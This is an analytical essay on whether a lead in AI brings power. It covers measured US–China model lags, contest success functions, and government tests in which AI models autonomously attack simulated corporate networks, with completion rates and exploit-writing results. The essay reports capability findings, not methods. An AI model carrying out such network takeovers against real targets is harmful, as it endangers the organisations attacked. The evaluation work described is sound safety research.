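# Whether the second-best AI still confers power: relative and absolute capability

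## The claim that the best AI brings the most power

Governments, AI companies and many of their critics assume that power goes to whoever directs the most capable AI. This assumption helps to explain why the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and it shapes how far American AI companies think they can slow down for safety. People who make it often don't distinguish between absolute capability, which is what an AI system can do regardless of what its rivals can do, and relative capability, which is how it compares with them. Coming second may reduce an actor's power only slightly if that power comes mainly from absolute capability, but even a small shortfall may reduce it greatly if it comes mainly from relative capability.

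Power here means the ability to get an outcome against resistance, a definition close to the sociologist Max Weber's. The resistance can come from a rival state with its own AI, a competing company, or a population without AI. An actor can therefore own excellent AI and gain no power from it, if those who resist have gained as much from theirs. Benefits that nobody contests do not count as power. A country whose AI finds a cure for a disease is better off, but it does not necessarily gain power over its rivals.

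The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and the follower is the actor with the second most capable. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has, usually given in months. In most of the current debate, the leader is the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the follower is China, home of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba. Treating each country as a single actor simplifies a good deal, since companies within each country also compete with one another.

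### Three versions of the thesis

The strong version of this claim is that the leader in AI can dominate everyone else. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, presents the remark as part of Trump's argument against slowing AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

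Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more careful form of the strong version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies in his industry improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, he writes that any slowdown in democratic countries "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over their authoritarian rivals, above all China. On this argument, a seven-month lead would allow at most seven months of delay, after which Chinese projects would pull ahead.

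Amodei fears that moment partly because he expects Chinese developers to run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He also fears that a leading China would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and accepts much of its premise, agreeing that the United States needs competitive drones and cyber defences. He objects that Amodei asserts, without demonstrating, that a lead in models would bring domination on the battlefield. The objection is fair to the passage, in which Amodei does not say how large a lead China would need.

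The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a less dramatic, proportional version of the claim in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (Ng, 2025). He expects a lead in AI to bring "a proportionate advantage in economic growth and national power", and contrasts this with an Olympic sprint, where a tiny difference in speed separates gold from silver. He argues that AI improves continuously, so there is no finish line to cross first, and that different countries lead in different parts of it. In his account, the United States has long been ahead in large-scale cloud AI and China in surveillance technology. On this view, a follower slightly behind the leader gets slightly less of what AI brings. Ng presents this as an expectation, not a measured result. He also doesn't specify how to measure an advantage in AI or an advantage in power, and "proportionate" has no clear meaning without both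 measures.

Sceptics of this claim argue that rank at the frontier matters little. Graylin (2026), in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that cheap and abundant models move strategic advantage "from who builds the best model to who deploys AI most effectively". Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of the Chinese market, expects competitors to copy any breakthrough and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more hawkish but has a related worry. He warns that America could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world to cheaper Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg article summarised in ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026). Both men think AI matters but doubt how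 much extra power comes from having the best of it.

On a graph of the leader's power over the follower against the size of the lead, the strong version of the claim is a step, the proportional version is a sloping straight line, and the sceptical version is a nearly flat line. All three could be right about different things. Bauschard gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. Such a gap would be a serious strategic advantage even if the two countries' general models were almost level, and a one-place lead on a leaderboard would not show whether it existed. He would ask whether a lead holds up outside a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

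### How far behind the second-best is

The most systematic measurement of the lag between the best Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from several dozen benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. To calculate the lag on any date, Epoch takes the best Chinese score to date and finds the last time the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had been the first American model to clearly exceed that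 score, in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

A second comparison is between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and closed ones. It overlaps heavily with the national comparison, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months and about 7 points behind on average, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months and 8 points. China's average lag is longer, at seven months, partly because the Chinese series includes the long gap of early 2024.

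Reports from late November 2026 describe a widening gap between American and Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to nine months, a projection that assumes two recent changes will hold Chinese developers back: tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, and stronger defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The article also cites a lower, measured figure, Epoch's estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and adds that newer American releases have probably widened the gap since.

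The same article gives the latest scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, including one that measures how often a model is likely to make things up. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore be due to the change in method.

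To avoid the effect of such changes, the engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks models on a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index. In his results as of 3 December 2026, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. On its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. Most of the open-weight models in Raschka's series matched a closed model released two to six months earlier. For DeepSeek's R1, which disrupted stock markets in January 2025, the gap was 130 days.

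### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement about the size of the gap comes from the units used to measure it. The same two models are 18 points apart on one scale and 31 on another. Measured in time, the follower is either two months behind or, according to more pessimistic reports about Chinese AI, has a lag that is growing toward nine months.

Percentages are the least informative measure of the gap. A capability index has no natural zero, so a percentage of the score depends on where the makers of the index chose to start counting. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2 on the current Intelligence Index and 8 percent below it on Raschka's fixed scale. Small percentage gaps, such as those reported between the US and China, therefore don't establish near-parity. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports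 a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank to 6 percent in June 2026, from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

Converting the gap from points into time helps, though imperfectly. The 8-point gap between open and closed models is about 5 percent of a frontier score in the high 150s. On Epoch AI's trend line, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch's direct count of the lag was four months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A strong American release adds several points to the gap on the day it appears, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

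The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. A follower that releases a model every few months is closest on release day and falls further behind until its next release. Rankings exaggerate this effect. The Korea Times reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because several American companies had released new models.

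A model's rank also depends on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Kimi K3 ranked below both on Artificial Analysis's independent index. Third-party figures deserve more trust because developers choose which results to publish, but any general index still averages over fields in which the gap may be much wider or narrower.

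All of these measures date models by public release, but the frontier includes systems that a company is still testing or using internally. An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk on how an American slowdown would affect China argues that release dates probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The essay adds two months to Epoch's seven, as a personal estimate. A frontier model may also never be released, which leaves an index no date to record. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions one release that OpenAI cancelled.

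Graylin puts the gap at only two to three months, down from 12 to 14. That estimate is close to Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model on release day and well below Epoch's averages for China. For public models, about half a year is a reasonable estimate, give or take a few months. If unreleased models are included, the gap is more likely to be eight or nine months. Both figures describe general capability while Chinese developers can still learn from American models. The essay in ChinaTalk estimates that without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

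### How large a lead would be enough

On the strong version of the thesis, a half-year lead matters a great deal if the step comes early but hardly at all if it is years away. Few people in the debate give a figure for the lead, but Anthropic does. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, it suggests that action on export controls and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities", and calls a lead of that size "enormously advantageous". The range is what Anthropic thinks policy might achieve, so a government can't use it to judge whether nine months would be too few. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, doubts that the lead should be measured in months of research progress at all, and thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI.

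Qian thinks there is a psychological reason why nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Benchmarks keep showing China months behind, she argues, yet many Americans still believe it is about to win because they count advantages that do little for frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips it lacks. No particular lead would settle worries like these, so the policy they support has no natural stopping point. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should tighten export controls and block distillation, so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody she spoke to had a clear answer.

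## Absolute capability, relative capability and the size of a lead

Suppose a test gives the leader's AI a score of A and the follower's AI a score of B. Each AI's absolute capability is its score, and relative capability is either the ratio of the two scores (A/B) or the difference between them (A − B). If the leader scores 110 and the follower scores 100, the ratio is 1.1 and the difference is 10. Which of these numbers matters depends on what the two actors use their AI for. In economics, an actor's payoff is what it gets out of a situation, and the same 10 percent lead can bring a large payoff, a small one or none.

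### Four payoff shapes

In the simplest case, the payoff depends only on an actor's own capability. A tax office that uses AI to find hidden income will find more of it with a better model, regardless of how good other countries' models are. This still counts as power, because the people hiding the income are resisting. The follower misses only the benefit of the leader's extra capability. If the benefit is proportional to capability, a tax office with 100 points of capability finds 9 percent less than one with 110. If the benefit is proportional to the square root of capability, it finds 5 percent less.

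A payoff can also jump at a threshold. A model that almost breaks into a computer network gets nothing. If breaking in takes 105 points, the leader gets in and the follower doesn't, so the whole payoff depends on the 10 percent lead. If it takes 90 points, both get in, and if it takes 150, neither does, so in those cases the lead makes no difference.

Many arguments that powerful nations should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, assume that an actor with AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage over competitors without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a clear goal, which is why there is no GDP race. They doubt that reaching AGI first would let the winner dominate the losers completely. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation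 *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, questions whether there has to be a fixed level at which an AI becomes dominant. Wu argues that dominance usually depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals, and that a small gap is rarely enough. Wu's example is the early American lead in nuclear weapons, which did not make the United States dominant over the Soviet Union.

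If Wu is right, the payoff depends on both scores, as it does when two sides fight over the same prize. Economists describe such a fight with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the strengths of both. In one relevant family of these formulas, the chances depend on the ratio of the strengths. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that multiplying both strengths by the same number then leaves the chances unchanged. In a second family, the chances depend on the difference, so adding the same amount to both strengths leaves them unchanged.

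The table below compares the four shapes when both systems become twice as capable and the leader stays 10 percent ahead. The next two subsections explain the settings m and k.

| Payoff shape | Leader 110, follower 100 | Leader 220, follower 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Own capability (benefit equals score) | 110 for the leader, 100 for the follower | 220 for the leader, 200 for the follower |
| Step at 105 points | Only the leader benefits | Both benefit equally |
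| Contest on the ratio (m = 5) | Leader wins 62% of the time | Leader wins 62% of the time |
| Contest on the difference (k = 0.04) | Leader wins 60% of the time | Leader wins 69% of the time |

### Contests that turn on the ratio

The usual ratio formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study how firms spend money on lobbying for government favours such as monopolies:

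p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here p is the leader's chance of winning, and the follower's chance is 1 − p. If the two sides can divide the prize, p can also stand for the leader's share of it. The larger the exponent m, the more a given lead raises p. With a 10 percent lead, the leader wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 62 percent at m = 5 and 87 percent at m = 20.

The effect of m is easier to see in the odds, which are the leader's chance of winning divided by the follower's. The odds equal the ratio of their strengths raised to the power m, or (A/B)^m. To win nine times out of ten, the leader needs nine times the follower's strength at m = 1, 1.55 times at m = 5, and 1.12 times at m = 20.

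Jia and colleagues interpret m as a measure of noise. In one derivation of the formula, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. When m is low, luck matters more than strength, and as m approaches zero the contest becomes a coin toss. When m is very high, the stronger side almost always wins, even if its lead is small. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls m the "mass effect parameter" and notes that Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat correspond to an infinite m.

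Some research competitions fit m = 1 exactly. Jia and colleagues describe a model by the economists Baye and Hoppe in which each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Suppose one firm runs 110 experiments and its rival runs 100. The best idea is equally likely to come from any of the 210 experiments, so the first firm wins 52 percent of the time (110/210). Its 10 percent lead in experiments gives it only a small advantage because a single lucky result decides the contest.

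Two of the views about AI and national power also imply different values of m. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, Andrew Ng expects a proportionate advantage, which matches m = 1, where each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total strength. The Olympic sprint he mentions has a very high m. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few percent would be decisive must believe either that m is high or that the leader has passed a threshold the other side hasn't reached.

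Two additions bring the formula closer to real conflicts. Multiplying one side's term by a fixed weight allows for a built-in advantage, such as a defender's position. Adding a constant to the denominator allows for a draw. With m = 1 and a constant of 100, a leader with 110 points wins about 35 percent of the time, a follower with 100 points wins 32 percent, and the rest of the contests are draws. If power means getting an outcome against resistance, a draw is a failure for the leader, whose chance of success is 35 percent with the constant and 52 percent without it.

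### Contests that turn on the difference

Hirshleifer argued that economists had overlooked a second family of contests, for which he proposed a logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(B − A)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter k plays the role of m in Tullock's formula and sets how much each extra unit of strength counts. At k = 0.04, a leader with 110 points beats a follower with 100 about 60 percent of the time. The same 10 percent lead gives a 51 percent chance when the scores are 11 and 10, and a 98 percent chance when they are 1,100 and 1,000. A fixed percentage lead therefore becomes more decisive as both sides grow stronger.

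One reason Hirshleifer wanted the difference formula is that it leaves a side that commits nothing to the contest with some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Under the ratio formula, that side loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything. Under the difference formula, a side with no units against an opponent with 100 keeps 2 percent at k = 0.04 and 12 percent at k = 0.02. He considers this realistic for wars between nations, because even a conqueror who meets no resistance has to spend resources on finding and extracting the spoils.

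The difference formula can also explain why some rivals don't fight. Suppose both sides start with no forces. Under the ratio formula, either side could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent by committing the smallest possible force, so peace is never stable. Under the difference formula, a small force brings only a small gain, which may not justify committing it. One side may also submit. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side commits about 66 units, and the second does best by committing none and accepting a share of 6.7 percent. The second side's forces are just as effective as the first's, but it gives in because it values the prize less.

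His remaining argument comes from military experience, which suggests that extra forces help most when they turn a slight inferiority into a slight superiority. The difference formula is steepest where the two sides are equal, while the ratio formula is steepest a little earlier. At m = 3, an extra unit adds most when a side has 79 percent of its opponent's strength. This objection weakens when m is high, since at m = 20 the steepest point is at 99.5 percent.

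Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit conflicts under nearly ideal conditions: a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective throughout. The difference formula suits conflicts in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Two automated trading systems competing for the same deals probably come close to the ideal conditions. A war across a large country and a cyberattack on networks the attacker has only partly mapped do not.

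An example in Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009) shows how much the choice between the difference and ratio formulas matters. Suppose we know the chance that two fighters will beat one. The difference formula gives 1,001 fighters the same chance against 1,000, because they also have one more fighter. The ratio formula gives that chance to 2,000 fighters against 1,000. Hwang devised a more general formula that includes both as limiting cases, and used battle data to see which was closer to the truth.

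Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, report that the ratio form fitted Hwang's data on seventeenth-century European wars. They found few other estimates from real battles. The main body of one widely used data set, on the Second World War, records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so researchers cannot use it to test the difference formula. In other fields, the competing formulas have fitted the data about equally well. The evidence for the ratio form in war is therefore thin. None of it concerns AI, so any value of m proposed for a contest between AI systems is an assumption.

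### Converting a lag into a ratio

Estimates of the gap between AI developers are usually in months, whereas both contest formulas need strengths. To convert one into the other, suppose that a measured capability doubles every T months and that the follower is L months behind. The follower's score today is the score that the leader had L months ago. Since then the leader's capability has doubled L/T times, so the leader's ratio is

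A/B = 2^(L/T)

The best-known measure of AI capability that grows by doubling is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. At that rate, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

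The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but more recent progress has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which updated the tasks in the test, reports a doubling time of about 131 days (a little over four months) measured from 2023, and 89 days measured from 2024. The table below shows the leader's ratio at several lags and doubling times.

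| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

A seven-month lag, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, is a factor of 2 at the older pace of doubling every seven months and about 3.4 at a four-month doubling time. When progress speeds up, the ratio grows even if the follower stays seven months behind. In a ratio contest with m = 1, this change would raise the leader's chance of winning from 67 to 77 percent. With m = 5, the chance would rise from 97 percent to almost 100, so the faster pace would hardly matter.

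In a contest that depends on the difference in capability, the follower's position worsens even if both sides keep doubling at the same pace. Suppose the leader's time horizon is two hours and the follower's is one. After both double, the horizons are four hours and two, and the gap has grown from one hour to two. If growth slows from doubling to a fixed number of units a month, the difference stays constant and the ratio shrinks towards 1. Wu raises a similar possibility, in which AI improves exponentially at first and much more slowly later, so the leader hits a bottleneck and the others catch up.

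The other two payoff shapes don't need the conversion. When a payoff depends only on an actor's own capability, the follower gets each benefit L months after the leader. When a payoff depends on crossing a threshold, the leader has the new capability to itself for L months, whatever the doubling time. Faster progress only makes that period start sooner.

### Limits of the time-horizon measure

The ratios in the table are sensitive to small changes in the measurement. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new set, it was 89 days for the same AI models. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, this revision alone changes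 the ratio for a seven-month lag from 3.9 to 5.3.

The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer. The gap between two models with very different time horizons could therefore be smaller or larger on a messy job.

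A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many uses that involve power. A commander, for example, would be unlikely to rely on a system that fails half the time. METR does not publish a time horizon for 99 percent success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short. But the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, and the conversion uses only the doubling time and the lag, so it gives about the same ratio at either success rate.

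Epoch AI measured the lag in the table on its own index, while METR measured the doubling time on a separate set of tasks. The conversion is exact only if Chinese models are also seven months behind on METR's tasks. If they do relatively badly on long tasks, the true ratio is larger than the one in the table.

### Why a ratio of task lengths is not a ratio of power

A more serious objection is that, even with perfect measurements, a model that can handle two-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as strong as one that can handle one-hour tasks, in the sense the contest formulas require. The ratio formula also gives different answers in different units. Seven months of recent progress multiplies task length by 3.4 if task length doubles every four months, but adds about 8 points to Epoch AI's index, or 5 percent of the best score. With m = 5, a leader seven months ahead wins almost every time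 if strength means task length, but less than 60 percent of the time if it means index points.

The two contest formulas are also closely related. Jia and colleagues note that replacing each strength with its logarithm turns the ratio formula into the difference formula. Two measures of AI capability are related in much the same way. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year while time horizons have been doubling three or four times a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 3 to 5 points. If that relationship holds, a contest that depends on the ratio of time horizons also depends on the difference in index points. Whether ratios or differences matter therefore depends on the scale used to measure capability.

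One reply to the objection is that adjusting m can account for the choice of units. Suppose that a side's real strength is its time horizon raised to some power a. Tullock's formula still works with time horizons, but the exponent becomes a × m. If a is 0.1, a leader with twice the time horizon is only 7 percent stronger, and would win 52 percent of the time at m = 1 but 80 percent at m = 20. The mathematics is sound, but a would still have to be measured by comparing the time horizons of opposing AI systems with the results of real contests between them. A single power would also fail to describe any capability that appears suddenly at a threshold.

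A low value of a is plausible wherever AI is only one of many things that make an actor strong. For Jia and Skaperdas, strength in the formula is military capacity, which a state produces from soldiers, equipment, logistics and much else. They report a study by Rotte and Schmidt of what decided battles from 1600 onwards. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26. Better technology had no statistically significant effect.

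That result may be biased, because the military historians who rated the armies' qualities already knew who had won and may have credited the winners with better leadership and morale. Armies that fought each other may also have had such similar technology that its effect was hard to detect. If so, the study provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger technological gap.

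## Capabilities that count once they are reached

If breaking into a network takes 105 points of capability, a follower with 100 cannot do it yet, but it keeps improving and will eventually reach 105. The value of getting there first depends on whether the capability is still worth having by then, and on whether 105 points is still enough.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A threshold is fixed if the same level of capability keeps producing the same useful result, whatever anyone else can do. A police force whose AI can transcribe and translate every phone call it intercepts doesn't lose that ability when another country's police acquire it. The leader is the only one with that particular capability until the follower reaches the same threshold.

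A moving threshold is one that becomes less valuable to have reached first as others catch up. Defenders can raise the level an attack requires by patching software and closing routes into a network, so that an attack that once worked now fails. Rivals can also make a capability worthless by matching it, even if the level it requires stays the same. A trading firm whose AI predicts prices a second ahead of the market profits from those predictions only until other firms' AI can do the same.

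Better defences don't always hurt the leader, because they hold up the follower too. Suppose both sides' AI improves at the same steady rate, the follower is L months behind, and the level needed for a successful attack rises at a fraction r of that rate. From the day it crosses the threshold, the leader has the capability to itself for

L / (1 − r)

months. If the threshold stays still, r is 0 and the period equals the lag. If the threshold rises half as fast as the AI improves, a six-month lag gives the leader 12 months alone. If it rises as fast as the AI improves, the follower never crosses it, and if it rises any faster, the leader soon drops below it as well. Real defences improve less smoothly than this, and a single patch can shut out everyone at once.

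### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Cyberattack is a good test case because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has given successive models the same task. Each model tries to take over The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers on four subnets. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take human experts about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out the whole sequence without human help.

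Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts.

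AISI says the jump in capability shown by both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came in April. Among the models AISI had tested, Anthropic therefore had this capability to itself for a few weeks at most. The United States had it exclusively for longer, because both companies are American.

The simulated network was an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

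### When the followers arrived

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It estimates that the two trail the frontier by four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, open-weight models lagged by six to ten months.

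The low end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The high end comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

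AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. Findings from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, support the warning. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, to be similar in overall capability to a model from December 2025 but similar in cyber capability to one from February 2026, which put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

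AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. Early evidence came from Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. At the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models in general, the first Chinese completion would have come in November.

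The table below shows how the models did with up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt. AISI thinks the best models would do better with a higher limit.

| Model | Results published | Full completions | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
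| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Whether Kimi K3 had reached the threshold depends on how reliable an attacker needs the AI to be. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try ten times unnoticed has about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once, while one who is stopped after the first attempt has only a 10 percent chance. The best American models were far more reliable by then, reaching step 28.5 on average. They were also much better at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. In a test on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, they gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

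Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests on the same set of flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but it has no commercial reason to overstate how good a competitor's product is.

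By then the American frontier had advanced. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, cites an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading US systems in cyber. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets a longer lag from Epoch AI's cyber index. Both figures compare GLM-5.3 with a frontier that keeps advancing, but for a fixed threshold, only the date of crossing matters. If the threshold is Mythos Preview's April score on the browser test, the US lost exclusive possession of that capability in August, after about four months, however much American models have improved since. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware, inside or outside China, can have the same capability.

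### Harder targets

The Last Ones never changes, so its threshold is fixed. Real networks get harder to attack, and in December 2026 AISI published results from a tougher simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network, Zero Energy, as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has endpoint protection (software that watches individual computers for attacks), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and no planted route for an attacker to find. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

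OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is a much sharper change from failure to success than in the results on The Last Ones, but it occurred in a simulation. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

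OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The capability needed to meet this definition rises as defences improve, because a network that was hardened against the attackers of 2024 may not be hardened against those of 2026.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. What those models can do will depend partly on the networks they are used against. The software on Zero Energy had no security updates from September 2026 or later. An organisation that installs updates within hours, as the centre advises, will be harder to attack in 2027 than Zero Energy was, but attacking one that installs none will take the same capability as before.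 Anthropic tried to use the lag to help defenders by giving Mythos Preview to trusted organisations first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

According to Epoch AI, some sceptics doubt that the April threshold mattered much, because GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. They have a point that test results do not necessarily translate into changes in the world. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, which AISI and CAISI switch off when they test American models, so its launch did not give everyone access to its full capability.

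### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

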